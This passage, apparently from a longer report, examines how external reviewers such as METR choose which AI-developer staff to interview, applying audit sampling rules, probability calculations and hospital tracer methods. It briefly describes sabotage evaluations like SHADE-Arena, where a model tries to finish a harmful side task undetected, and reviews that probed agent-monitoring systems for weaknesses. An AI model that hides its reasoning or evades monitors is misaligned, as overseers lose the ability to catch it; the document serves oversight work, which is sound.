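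The choice of interviewees matters more for some findings than for others. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. This estimate depends little on which employees METR met, because it comes from benchmark scores. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

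METR also tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. To explain the change, a reviewer needs to know how researchers work and what else changed at the same time, so the choice of interviewees could matter a lot to the explanation.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic after getting this access. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

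The opening statement of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic used this right to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

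The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in late November. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying it could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

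Protecting research secrets is a good reason to redact what interviewees said about training methods, but not to withhold how the reviewer found the interviewees. If a report said that the reviewer chose ten people from a staff list and the developer nominated five, competitors would learn almost nothing, and readers could better judge how far to trust the interviews.

Towards the end of the assessment, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

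Reviewers who work in the company's offices can meet staff without asking the company to arrange every conversation. If they have access to the staff directory, they can also sample from a list that nobody drew up for the review. But people who sit near the reviewers, or who enjoy talking to them, are not a random sample of the staff. Reviewers still need to decide whom to approach and record why, especially when they use an informal conversation as evidence.

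### Sixteen answers to Anthropic's own survey

Anthropic chose the respondents for the staff survey behind its February 2026 risk report, wrote the questions, followed up on the answers and summarised the result. No outside reviewer was involved at that stage. METR examined the survey afterwards, when it reviewed the part of the report about models that could automate research.

METR refers to 16 responses but does not say how many people Anthropic had asked or how it had picked them. Those details affect how much weight the result deserves. If Anthropic sent the survey to only 16 experts, a reader would mainly want to know why it chose them, but if it sent the survey to 200, the reader would also want to know why 184 did not answer. METR recommended a larger sample in future and a better description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

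The company knew who the respondents were and followed up with the five by direct message. It also opened the survey by telling staff that this was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4 for AI research, a capability level in Anthropic's safety policy. METR did not think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate, but it thought the survey's title and opening statement could plausibly make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out.

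METR classed the small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one. The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have had to choose that answer. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

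METR was right to rank the problems in this order, because even a thousand well-chosen employees answering the same question could not have shown that the risk was very low. Sample size would matter more with a better question. If 18% of a large staff thought the model had reached the threshold, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic's sample may not have been random, so even this modest assurance may not apply.

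Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that this counted the one missing answer as a "no". METR left the objection out of a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It eventually agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a key field of research.

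METR's account of its review mentions unpublished documents and a Slack channel shared with Anthropic staff, but no interviews with the respondents. There were only 16 respondents, and Anthropic knew who they were. A reviewer could have spoken privately to all of them in a few days, and asked the 11 whose answers had raised no questions how they had understood the threshold.

The review's terms also gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions. Under such a veto, a reviewer can still press for interviews, but the developer can stop the public from learning that it refused the requests.

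### The five cases compared

A reviewer with the right to approach employees may still interview few of them. METR had that right at Anthropic in 2025 and met one person. A year later, with more people and more time, it held about 15 interviews there. A reviewer negotiating access should therefore ask for a number of interviews and a deadline for completing them, as well as permission.

Interviews probably matter less in some of METR's other work at developers. METR's list of posts includes two three-week attempts to find weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. A reviewer who gets past a monitoring system has shown that it is weak, whatever the staff say about it. Interviews become more useful afterwards, for finding out whether anyone had already noticed the weakness.

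In the table, "undisclosed" means that METR's full account of its review omits the detail. If a narrower document omits a detail, the table names that document.

| Case | Who chose | Pool | Number | Terms | What staff said or added | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Employees could volunteer; METR could also approach others | Staff with relevant knowledge who had not seen the checklist answers | One; number of volunteers undisclosed | Private one-to-one interviews; Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | No substantial inconsistency with the checklist | Checklist answers unpublished; interviewee's role undisclosed |
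| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | Not stated in METR's introduction | OpenAI staff with knowledge of the incident | Not stated in METR's introduction | Six days on site; OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact | Answers to questions, and more data on request | Earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's own investigation |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, agreed September 2026 | Not stated in Anthropic's outline | Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information | No results on METR's list by 23 November | Eight weeks, with a possible extension | No results on METR's list by 23 November | Anthropic's outline does not mention staff of the partner that built the tests |
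| METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Not stated in Lorica's summary | Anthropic employees; teams not stated in Lorica's summary | About 15 | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | Lorica's summary does not separate interview evidence from other data | Unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models; for readers, most of the key evidence |
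| Anthropic's staff survey, February 2026 | Anthropic; method not stated in METR's review | Anthropic staff; number invited not stated in METR's review | 16 responses | Anthropic knew who gave which answer and followed up with five | 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up; one gave no direct answer | METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations |

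## Drawing a sample of staff: methods from financial and management-system audits

None of the published accounts of these five cases mentions a staff list from which the reviewer drew names. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem with records. They cannot check every invoice, and the audited company supplies the invoices and may not want some of them examined. The bodies that set auditing standards have therefore written rules for checking that a list is complete, picking items from it and deciding which employees to question.

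Rules and guidance from three bodies are useful here. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that Australia, Malaysia, the UK and other countries issue in national editions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes guidance on auditing management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to control something such as quality or information security.

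The sampling rules were written for selecting records rather than people. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American sampling standard, sampling might not apply when an auditor asks staff how a control works without trying to estimate how often it fails. Auditors follow separate rules when they question employees. A reviewer who picks interviewees at random is combining two sets of rules that weren't designed to be used together, so some of the arithmetic needs adjusting.

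### Checking that the staff list is complete

An auditor cannot find items missing from a list by sampling that list. If a company has hidden some unpaid bills, a sample of its recorded bills will not reveal them, however large the sample. The PCAOB advises auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. For hidden bills, they can look at payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether it had recorded the bills it was paying. For unrecorded sales, they can start from shipping documents.

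The IAASB has a similar rule in its own sampling standard, ISA 530. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian edition of that standard, tells auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample is complete. The IAASB's rules on fraud also specifically require this for journal entries, the bookkeeping records that a dishonest manager could use to alter the accounts.

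A reviewer can check a staff list against the payroll, first by comparing the number of people on the list with the number the company paid in the same teams on the same date, and then by comparing names. The developer needs to provide only names, teams, job titles and start dates, not salaries. Payroll is a good source because the company keeps it for another purpose, and an employee left off it would soon complain about not being paid.

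Comparing every name on the payroll with the developer's list is worthwhile because a sample can miss omissions. If the reviewer checked 30 names drawn at random from a payroll of 400, they would have about a 96% chance of finding an omission if the list left out 40 people, but only about a 47% chance if it left out eight. A computer can compare all 400 names in seconds.

Payroll does not include everyone either. The table shows how a developer's first list of 352 technical staff might grow to 400.

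| Group | People | Where the reviewer can find them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's first list | 352 | Supplied by the developer |
| Employees on leave | 9 | Current payroll |
| Employees who have moved to other teams since testing began | 12 | Payroll from the start of testing |
| Contractors | 21 | Supplier invoices, or the list of active computer accounts |
| Other employees missing from the list | 6 | Current payroll |
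| Complete sampling frame | 400 | |

Contractors are easy to miss because another company pays them, but they may have run some of the tests. People who changed teams may know about the early stages of the work, or may have moved because they disagreed with how it was going. An employee on leave might not be available for weeks, but should still be on the sampling frame so that the reviewer knows whom they could not interview.

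The six unexplained omissions may have an innocent cause. For example, an out-of-date list could leave out six people from six different teams. But if all six came from the evaluation team, the reviewer should ask why before drawing any names.

The frame should also cover the whole period the claim is about. The PCAOB says auditors testing a control should ideally be able to select items from the whole period under audit. If a claim is about testing done between March and June, the frame should include everyone who worked on the tests in those months, even if they now do something else. People who have resigned belong on a separate list, because the developer cannot schedule interviews with them.

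The reviewer should decide what counts as technical staff. A developer that defines the term by department might leave out people in a legal or product team who helped decide which tests to run. A definition based on what people did is harder for the developer to narrow.

### Ways of picking names

ISA 530 requires auditors to choose items so that "each sampling unit in the population has a chance of selection" (AUASB edition). The PCAOB has almost the same rule. Both standards allow statistical and non-statistical sampling. In statistical sampling, the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to estimate how far the sample might differ from the whole population.

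To draw a random sample, the reviewer can number the names in the frame from 1 to 400 and have a computer pick numbers at random. The reviewer should run the draw, perhaps with someone from the developer watching so that neither side can dispute it later.

In systematic selection, the reviewer takes names from a list at a fixed interval. To choose 16 people from 400, the reviewer picks a random starting point among the first 25 names and takes every 25th name after it. If the list is sorted by team, this spreads the interviews across teams. But the AUASB warns auditors to check that the interval does not match a pattern in the list. If the company had 16 teams of 25, each with its manager listed first, a start at number 1 would select 16 managers, and any other start would select none.

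In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a fixed method while trying to avoid bias. A reviewer might scroll through the staff list and stop at names here and there. ISA 530 lists this as one of the main selection methods but rules it out for statistical sampling. The PCAOB accepts it for obtaining a representative sample when testing account balances. It is a poor way to choose people because a reviewer can easily favour names familiar from published papers or skip people in distant time zones. Selecting names with a random number generator is free and avoids this bias.

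Block selection takes adjacent items, such as all the invoices from one week. Adjacent items tend to be alike, so the AUASB considers the method rarely appropriate for drawing conclusions about the whole population. A reviewer who interviews five people from one team and then describes the whole company is using much the same method.

ISO calls selection by an auditor's own expertise "judgement-based sampling". According to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), auditors can base their choices on earlier audits, known risks and the complexity of the organisation's processes. But they can then make "no statistical estimate of the effect of uncertainty" on their findings. In May 2026, ISO replaced this edition with *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), whose foreword lists only additions on remote auditing and virtual locations as the main changes.

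Targeted selection of staff is a form of judgement-based sampling, so it can't show how common an interviewee's experience is. If four of five targeted engineers complain about deadlines, the reviewer learns that the problem exists but can't conclude that 80% of all engineers have it.

Auditors often combine judgement with sampling. Under the PCAOB's rules, they individually examine any items that are too important to leave to chance and then sample from the rest. They can also divide the rest into groups of similar items and take some from each. The IAASB calls this stratification and each group a stratum.

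The AUASB cautions that results from one stratum apply only to that stratum. Interviews with the evaluation team can support a conclusion about how that team works, but to draw one about security, a reviewer has to interview security staff.

Readers who know only which standard an auditor followed cannot tell how the auditor chose a sample. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, found that most audit firms start from similar statistical models but add their own guidance and preferences, and end up with substantially different methods. If a safety reviewer reported only "sampling in line with ISA 530", readers would have little idea whom the reviewer interviewed or why.

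### Questioning staff at different ranks

The fraud rules deal more directly with choosing people. IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), or ISA 240 (Revised), applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to ask managers "and other appropriate individuals" whether they know of any fraud. Managers can often help auditors find fraud by their employees, but the IAASB warns that asking them is "unlikely to provide useful information" about fraud by management.

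The IAASB therefore suggests asking others, including "employees with different levels of authority", operating staff not directly involved in financial reporting, and people who process complex or unusual transactions, as well as their supervisors. It also mentions company lawyers, ethics officers and whoever handles allegations of fraud.

PCAOB's *AS 2110* has a similar list and explicitly gives the choice to the auditor. The auditor "should identify other individuals within the company" to question, based on who might know more about fraud or be able to corroborate what managers have said. Managers can still suggest names, but an auditor who questioned only those people would not be following this rule. The rule is the clearest precedent in financial auditing for letting a safety reviewer choose interviewees.

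Questioning staff at several ranks helps uncover honest mistakes as well as fraud in an AI developer's safety claims, since engineers may know about skipped tests that the head of safety never heard of. Engineers are also a better source than the head of safety on whether executives pressured the testing team, especially if she was one of those executives.

ISO's advice applies to any management system, including those where nobody suspects dishonesty. ISO recommends interviewing people "from appropriate levels and functions" who carry out the activities under audit. It also advises auditors to interview top management to find out whether they understand the issues their system is supposed to control, which a reviewer who met only engineers would not learn.

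Interviewing staff at several ranks also lets a reviewer compare their answers. If the head of safety says the team had two weeks for testing and an engineer says four days, either at least one of them is mistaken or they are describing different things. IAASB and PCAOB rules both require auditors to follow up such inconsistencies.

Auditors also find people at different ranks through a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its start to its entry in the accounts. At each important step, according to the PCAOB, they question the staff about what the procedure requires. A reviewer could follow one evaluation in the same way, from the decision to run it, through setup, testing and scoring, to the summary that executives read before the release. This would identify someone who did part of the work at each step, so the reviewer wouldn't have to guess from job titles.

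The IAASB also requires auditors to "incorporate an element of unpredictability" in what they check, when and how much, because people who know an auditor's usual procedures are better able to hide things. Suggested variations include changing the sampling method, dividing the population differently, checking at unexpected times and visiting without notice.

Reviewers will have more need to make their selection unpredictable as they return to the same developers. METR has already carried out several reviews at Anthropic, and staff there could reasonably guess which teams it will ask to see next. A reviewer could divide the staff by team in one review and by length of service in the next, draw a few of the names on the morning of the interviews, or include someone from a team that appears unrelated to the claim.

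Short-notice interviews disrupt people's work, even at an honest developer. The reviewer can limit the disruption by giving normal notice to most interviewees and short notice to three or four. Even a few late selections make it hard for the developer to prepare every interviewee in advance.

Auditors must also avoid designing checks that favour evidence supporting management. A reviewer can use the same rule to test any interview plan. If a plan to check whether testing was thorough includes the four people who wrote the test report but nobody who could have seen a test fail, it is biased towards confirming the report, even though the reviewer chose all four.

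Asking questions is not enough, however well an auditor chooses the people to ask. The SEC, which oversees US securities markets, reports in its statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that PCAOB inspectors have found auditors responding to fraud risks only by asking questions, which the inspectors treated as a deficiency.

### The chance of missing everyone who knows

A reviewer can calculate how likely a random draw is to miss everyone who knows about a problem. If *N* people are on the frame, *K* of them know about the problem and the reviewer interviews *n*, the chance of missing all *K* is

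P(miss) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The top of the fraction counts the groups of interviewees that contain nobody who knows, and the bottom counts all possible groups.

Take a developer with 400 technical staff, eight of whom know that the team skipped important tests. The reviewer interviews 15 people at random. The first interviewee has a 392 in 400 chance of not knowing, the next has a 391 in 399 chance if the first did not know, and so on for 15 people:

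392/400 × 391/399 × … × 378/386 ≈ 0.73

The reviewer therefore has about a 27% chance of meeting at least one of the eight. To raise this to 95%, the reviewer would have to interview 124 people, which no developer is likely to allow.

The chance improves greatly if the reviewer knows which team to sample. If all eight work in a 40-person evaluation team and the reviewer draws six people from that team, the chance of meeting at least one of the eight is about 76%, with fewer than half as many interviews. But those six interviews would reach none of them if they worked in security instead.

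Choosing teams at random first does not solve this. If the company has ten teams of 40 and the reviewer draws three teams and then five people from each, the chance of interviewing at least one of the eight is about 21%. That is lower than the 27% for 15 people drawn from the whole staff, because the eight all work in one team and there is a 70% chance that the reviewer does not draw it.

Meeting someone who knows is only useful if that person speaks up. Suppose each of the eight would mention the problem half the time, independently of the others. The chance that the reviewer hears nothing is then

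P(silence) = Σ [C(*K*, *m*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *m*) / C(*N*, *n*)] × (1/2)^*m*

where *m* is the number of interviewees who know, and the sum runs over every possible value of *m*. In the 40-person team, the six interviewees include nobody who knows 23.6% of the time, one person 42.0% of the time, two people 26.2% of the time and three or more 8.2% of the time. One person stays silent half the time, two both stay silent a quarter of the time, and so on. Adding these up gives about a 52% chance of silence, so the reviewer hears about the problem only 48% of the time.

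If the list omits all eight people, the chance of reaching them is zero.

The table shows how much interviews that reveal no problem should reassure a reviewer who initially thinks there is a 20% chance of one. It assumes that eight people would know of the problem and that nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist.

| Interviews | Chance of hearing of the problem if all who know speak up | Chance if each speaks up half the time | Belief after a clean result, if all speak up | Belief after a clean result, if each speaks up half the time |
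|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 drawn from all 400 staff | 27% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| 6 drawn from the 40-person team that knows | 76% | 48% | 6% | 12% |
| Any number, from a list that omits all eight | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns use Bayes' rule. For six interviews with staff who speak up half the time, a clean result has a 52% chance if the problem exists and a 100% chance if it does not. After a clean result, the reviewer's probability that the problem exists falls from 20% to 0.20 × 0.52 / (0.20 × 0.52 + 0.80 × 1), or about 12%.

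So 15 random interviews across the company that raise no concerns should barely change the reviewer's mind. They lower a 20% belief to 18% if staff are reluctant to speak, and only to 16% if everyone is completely open. A review that reported "15 randomly chosen employees raised no concerns" would sound much more reassuring than it should.

The reviewer will not know how many people are aware of a problem, and it may be fewer than eight. If only two people know, 15 random interviews across the company have about a 7% chance of reaching at least one of them, while six interviews within their team have about a 28% chance.

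Auditors usually work with larger samples. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who will tolerate a control failing up to 5% of the time checks 60 items and finds no failures. The auditor may conclude that the risk of the true failure rate being above 5% is acceptably low, because if the control failed 5% of the time, 60 random items would all be clean only about one time in 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05).

A similar standard would be demanding in a small team. In the team of 40, 5% is two people, and the reviewer would have to interview 31 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one of them. The reviewer might as well interview everyone. The AUASB notes that sampling is often less efficient than other methods for small populations. If only eight or ten people ran the tests behind a claim, the reviewer should try to meet all of them.

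### Why interviews are not like invoices

The formula was designed for items such as invoices, which are either right or wrong and do not affect one another. Anyone who reads an invoice will see the same error, but an employee may tell one reviewer about a problem and not another, depending on whether they trust the reviewer and what happened to the last colleague who complained.

People on the same team also tend to stay silent for the same reasons. The 48% figure assumed that each person decides independently whether to speak. If instead the whole team either feels free to talk or feels unable to, with an even chance of each, the reviewer hears about the problem in only half of the cases where the draw reaches someone who knows. The draw does so 76% of the time, so the chance of hearing about the problem falls to about 38%.

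The difference is much larger when the reviewer interviews more people. If the 40 team members decide independently whether to speak, interviewing all of them would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time, and a clean result would lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to about 0.1%. If they all speak or stay silent together, the interviews would reveal the problem only 50% of the time. A clean result would then lower the estimate to about 11%, hardly better than after six interviews with people who decide independently.

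Interviewing more people on the same team is therefore a poor way to overcome a culture of silence. A reviewer would often do better to talk to someone who knows about the work but reports to a different manager, such as the security analyst who looked after the test machines. A contractor or former team member may also feel less pressure to stay silent, though contractors who want their contract renewed may feel more.

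Colleagues also talk between interviews. After the first two meetings, the rest of the team may know what the reviewer is asking, and someone who was ready to mention a problem may find out that nobody else has. This is a good reason to hold a team's interviews close together, ideally within a day or two.

The formula also divides the staff into people who know about the problem and people who don't, but some may know only part of it. One engineer might know exactly which tests the team skipped, while another knows only that the team finished suspiciously early. The formula is too pessimistic if several partial accounts could reveal the problem even when the draw misses all eight people who know the whole story.

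A sample of interviews can give too optimistic a picture if the reviewer hears about a problem and fails to recognise it. The PCAOB counts this as "nonsampling risk", which covers every way an audit can go wrong apart from an unlucky sample. An auditor who examines every invoice can still read a false one without noticing the error. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't understand how a test works might hear an engineer describe a serious shortcut and take it for normal practice.

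Because of these complications, the percentages are better for comparing plans than for stating how likely a hidden problem is. They reliably show that six interviews in the right team are more useful than 15 across the company, and that an incomplete list can make both useless. They do not justify reporting a 12% chance that the developer skipped tests.

The interviews also need to catch less when the reviewer has other evidence that could reveal a problem. An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard uses a simple model that treats the chance of missing an error as the product of the chances that each safeguard misses it. An auditor who assumes that an error would occur and that the company's own controls would not stop it might accept a 5% chance of missing it. If the auditor's other checks would miss it 10% of the time, the sample can miss it half the time, because 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.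 Without other checks, the sample can miss it at most 5% of the time.

By this reasoning, six interviews that miss a problem 52% of the time could be enough alongside a document review that catches nine problems in ten, though they would be far from enough alone. But multiplying the miss rates assumes that the checks fail independently. If the developer chose the documents and also wrote the staff list, one omission could make both checks miss the same problem. The PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula.

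### A sample plan for 400 people

A practical plan for the company with 400 technical staff combines targeted and random selection. The claim is still that the developer tested its model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, so most of the interviews are with the evaluation, post-training and security teams. The reviewer has time for 25 interviews of 45 minutes each, or about 19 hours of staff time.

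The reviewer first chooses six people by name, because the claim depends on their work. They are the head of safety, the executive who approved the release, the two engineers who ran the biology and cyber tests, the post-training engineer responsible for the released version, and the analyst who looked after the test machines. The reviewer can find most of these names in work records. As in a financial audit, the reviewer removes anyone certain to be interviewed from the sampling frame before the random draw.

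The other 19 interviewees are drawn at random from eight strata, which are the frontline staff and the managers in each of four groups. Frontline staff are those who do the work the claim describes or other hands-on technical work. The last two columns show the chance of hearing about a problem if eight frontline staff in a given group know of it and none of the six named people does.

| Group | Frontline staff | Managers | Chosen by name | Random frontline interviews | Random manager interviews | Chance of hearing if all speak up | Chance if each speaks up half the time |
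|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 34 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 79% | 50% |
| Post-training | 70 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 21% |
| Security | 34 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 58% | 33% |
| All other technical teams | 205 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11% | 6% |
| Senior leaders | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 343 | 57 | 6 | 15 | 4 | | |

The plan gives the reviewer a better view of the teams behind the claim but less coverage of the rest of the company. If the reviewer drew all 25 people at random from the 400, the chance of meeting at least one of the eight would be about 41% wherever they worked. Under the plan, the chance is nearly double that if the eight are in the evaluation team, but only 11% if they are among the 230 people in other teams. This trade-off is sensible for a claim about testing, but for a claim about the company's safety culture as a whole, the reviewer should spread the interviews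 more evenly.

The four interviews outside the main teams are still worthwhile because they give everyone in the other teams some chance of selection, so the developer can't be sure that a problem there will stay hidden. They may also show that the work was organised differently than the documents describe, for example if an infrastructure engineer turns out to have run some of the tests.

Drawing managers separately ensures that the sample includes both managers and frontline staff. Otherwise, a random draw of six people from the evaluation team would include no managers about a third of the time. One manager per group is too few to describe managers in general, but the reviewer can compare that manager's account with the frontline staff's. The eight senior leaders not chosen by name cannot be selected, so the plan cannot support conclusions about senior leaders as a group.

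People in different groups have very different chances of selection, so the reviewer has to weight their answers. Suppose two of the 15 randomly chosen frontline staff say they had too little time, and both work in evaluations. That is 13% of the sample, but evaluation staff are heavily over-represented in it. Weighting each group's answers by its size lowers the estimate for all frontline staff to about 4%. For a claim about testing, however, it matters more that two of the five evaluation engineers said they had too little time. Five people are too few to show whether most of the team agrees, but those two answers are a strong reason to interview more of the team.

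The reviewer should leave the six named people's answers out of such estimates. They were chosen because they were likely to know something unusual, so they don't represent their colleagues. The same applies to anyone the reviewer meets through a referral. The reviewer should set aside two or three extra interviews for referrals.

A reviewer with time for only ten interviews should cover fewer groups rather than interview fewer people in every group. For example, the reviewer could keep four of the named people, including both test engineers, and draw six at random from the remaining 38 in the evaluation team. If eight people in the team knew of a problem and all eight were among those 38, the reviewer would still have about a 78% chance of interviewing at least one of them. The reviewer would have to limit the report's conclusion to the evaluation team's work.

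The reviewer should write the plan before the draw, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the answers. For statistical samples, ISO advises auditors to record the population they meant to sample, the criteria and methods they used, the number of samples they evaluated and the results. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the public draft of the current edition, adds that auditors should report significant obstacles. A safety reviewer could publish the size and date of the staff list, how the reviewer checked it, how many people came from each group and how many the reviewer chose by name, without identifying anyone in the larger groups.

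## Finding the people who do the work on evaluations, post-training and security

The sample plan for 400 people reserved six interviews for people whose work the claim depends on. To fill those places, a reviewer has to identify who did the work behind a sentence in the safety case, without relying on the developer to suggest names.

### From a claim to a name

A safety case usually supports a broad claim with narrower ones. The reviewer can trace these to specific work, such as running an experiment or operating a control, and then find out who did it, changed it, reviewed it or objected to it.

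In the sabotage report that METR reviewed, for example, Anthropic (2025) claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. Part of the support came from three tests, including SHADE-Arena, in which the model had to complete an ordinary task and, without getting caught, a harmful side task. Opus 4 did badly, but a bad score can also mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. Anthropic described its attempt to bring out the model's abilities as a "moderate effort" that included prompting and some small-scale extra training, which did not work.

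The reviewer can now look for whoever wrote the prompts, whoever ran the extra training, and whoever decided that a moderate effort was enough. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review of the report, so its members would be good people to ask about objections. Anthropic also admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability on any of the three tests. Caveats like this can be useful leads because someone may have pressed for them.

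Work records usually name the people who do this work. Run logs show who started a test, when it ran and whether it crashed. Code history, the record of changes to a program, shows who edited the test or its scoring and who approved the edit. Research papers list their authors. For controls that run all the time, on-call rotas show who was on duty, and incident tickets show who reported, investigated and closed each problem.

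All these records have gaps. Logs omit tests that nobody ran, so the reviewer should compare them with the original test plan and ask to meet whoever proposed the missing tests. Author lists may omit contractors and include people who only commented on a draft. Code history is also becoming a poorer guide as AI agents write more of the code. secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes Anthropic's statement that AI writes a large percentage of its code. For an AI-written change, the reviewer should look for the employee who gave the agent the task, since the person who approved the change may have only glanced at it.

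Objections are the hardest thing to trace, though a document sometimes points to them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions five staff whose first answers to Anthropic's capability survey implied a higher risk, including two who thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. All five would have been obvious choices for an interview. But people often object in meetings where nobody takes minutes, and then the reviewer has to rely on referrals from colleagues who were there.

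### How hospital surveyors follow one patient

Hospital inspectors have a well-developed method of finding frontline staff through records. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, sends surveyors who "trace" individual patients. According to its *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet*, they follow patients through the organisation's whole process of care, looking for problems within a step or where one process meets another. The surveyor chooses the patient and uses the patient's record as a guide. According to the slide presentation *Joint Commission Tracer Methodology*, tracers take up 60% or more of a survey.

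The patient's path through the hospital largely determines which staff the surveyor meets. If a patient arrived through the emergency department, had an operation and is now recovering on a ward, the surveyor can talk to staff in all three places. Joint Commission International (2018) advises surveyors to question staff rather than management, and to ask about the patient being traced rather than hypothetical situations.

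Surveyors also add people to their interviews as they go. Relias Media's *Educating staff on tracer methodology is a must* describes a surveyor who was discussing a patient with a nurse on a children's ward when a question came up about the patient's emergency care. The surveyor asked whether the emergency nurse was in that day, and the two nurses answered the questions together. In Relias Media's *JCAHO gets praise for new survey style*, a Joint Commission official says that surveyors in an emergency department may notice an employee admitting someone in a nearby cubicle and ask how frontline staff do that job.

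Managers find it hard to prepare for a survey when surveyors can pick any patient. Paradise Valley Hospital in California told its staff before a survey that this could happen. Its director of performance improvement said in *Accreditation Field Report* that the difficulty for management was not knowing where the surveyors were going.

The evidence that tracers work better than other methods is mostly testimony. The Joint Commission introduced them in January 2004. In Relias Media's *Facilities comply with JCAHO patient ed regs*, Michael Alcenius, an associate director at the Commission, calls them a much better way to evaluate a hospital's patient education programme. Surveyors used to interview programme leaders, who could explain the policies, but the surveyors never saw whether the system worked in practice. This criticism is plausible and applies equally to a safety reviewer who meets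 only the head of safety. But Alcenius worked for the organisation that introduced tracers, and he doesn't say how many problems they found that the old interviews missed.

Hospitals can also rehearse for surveys. The Joint Commission itself publishes a ten-step guide to mock tracers, in which people play the surveyor, partly to keep a hospital ready for a survey at any time. Rehearsals may well improve care, but they also give staff practice at answering a surveyor's questions. A hospital with something to hide benefits less from that practice if the surveyor picks a case that nobody expected.

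A safety reviewer could trace a test score, a saved version of a model, a training environment or a security exception in the same way. For example, the reviewer could pick a test score from the safety case, perhaps at random so that the developer cannot steer the choice towards its tidiest experiment. The reviewer would then do an auditor's walkthrough in reverse, from the published figure back to the original transcripts. Many of the people involved will work remotely or will have moved on to the next model, so the reviewer is less likely to run into them by chance than in a hospital.

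### Whom to look for

The table lists the people a reviewer is most likely to need in each area. It describes them by what they did because job titles vary between developers.

| Area | Person | Where the name may appear | What managers may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tried to bring out the model's best performance | Run logs, saved prompts | Which methods the team never tried |
| Evaluations | Set the cut-off for a worrying result | Drafts of the test plan | Whether the cut-off moved after the first scores came in |
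| Evaluations | Ran out of time | Cancelled or unfinished runs | Which tests the team shortened or dropped |
| Evaluations | Read the transcripts | Review notes, comments on test runs | How many transcripts nobody read |
| Post-training | Designed the rewards | Code history of the training environments | What the scoring code really rewarded |
| Post-training | Used early versions of the model | Internal feedback channels | Odd behaviour that disappeared before release |
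| Security | Handled incidents | On-call rotas, incident tickets | Which alerts staff closed without a full investigation |
| Security | Granted access | Permission records | Which temporary permissions never expired |
| Security | Approved exceptions | Approval requests | How many exceptions were in force at once |

### Evaluations

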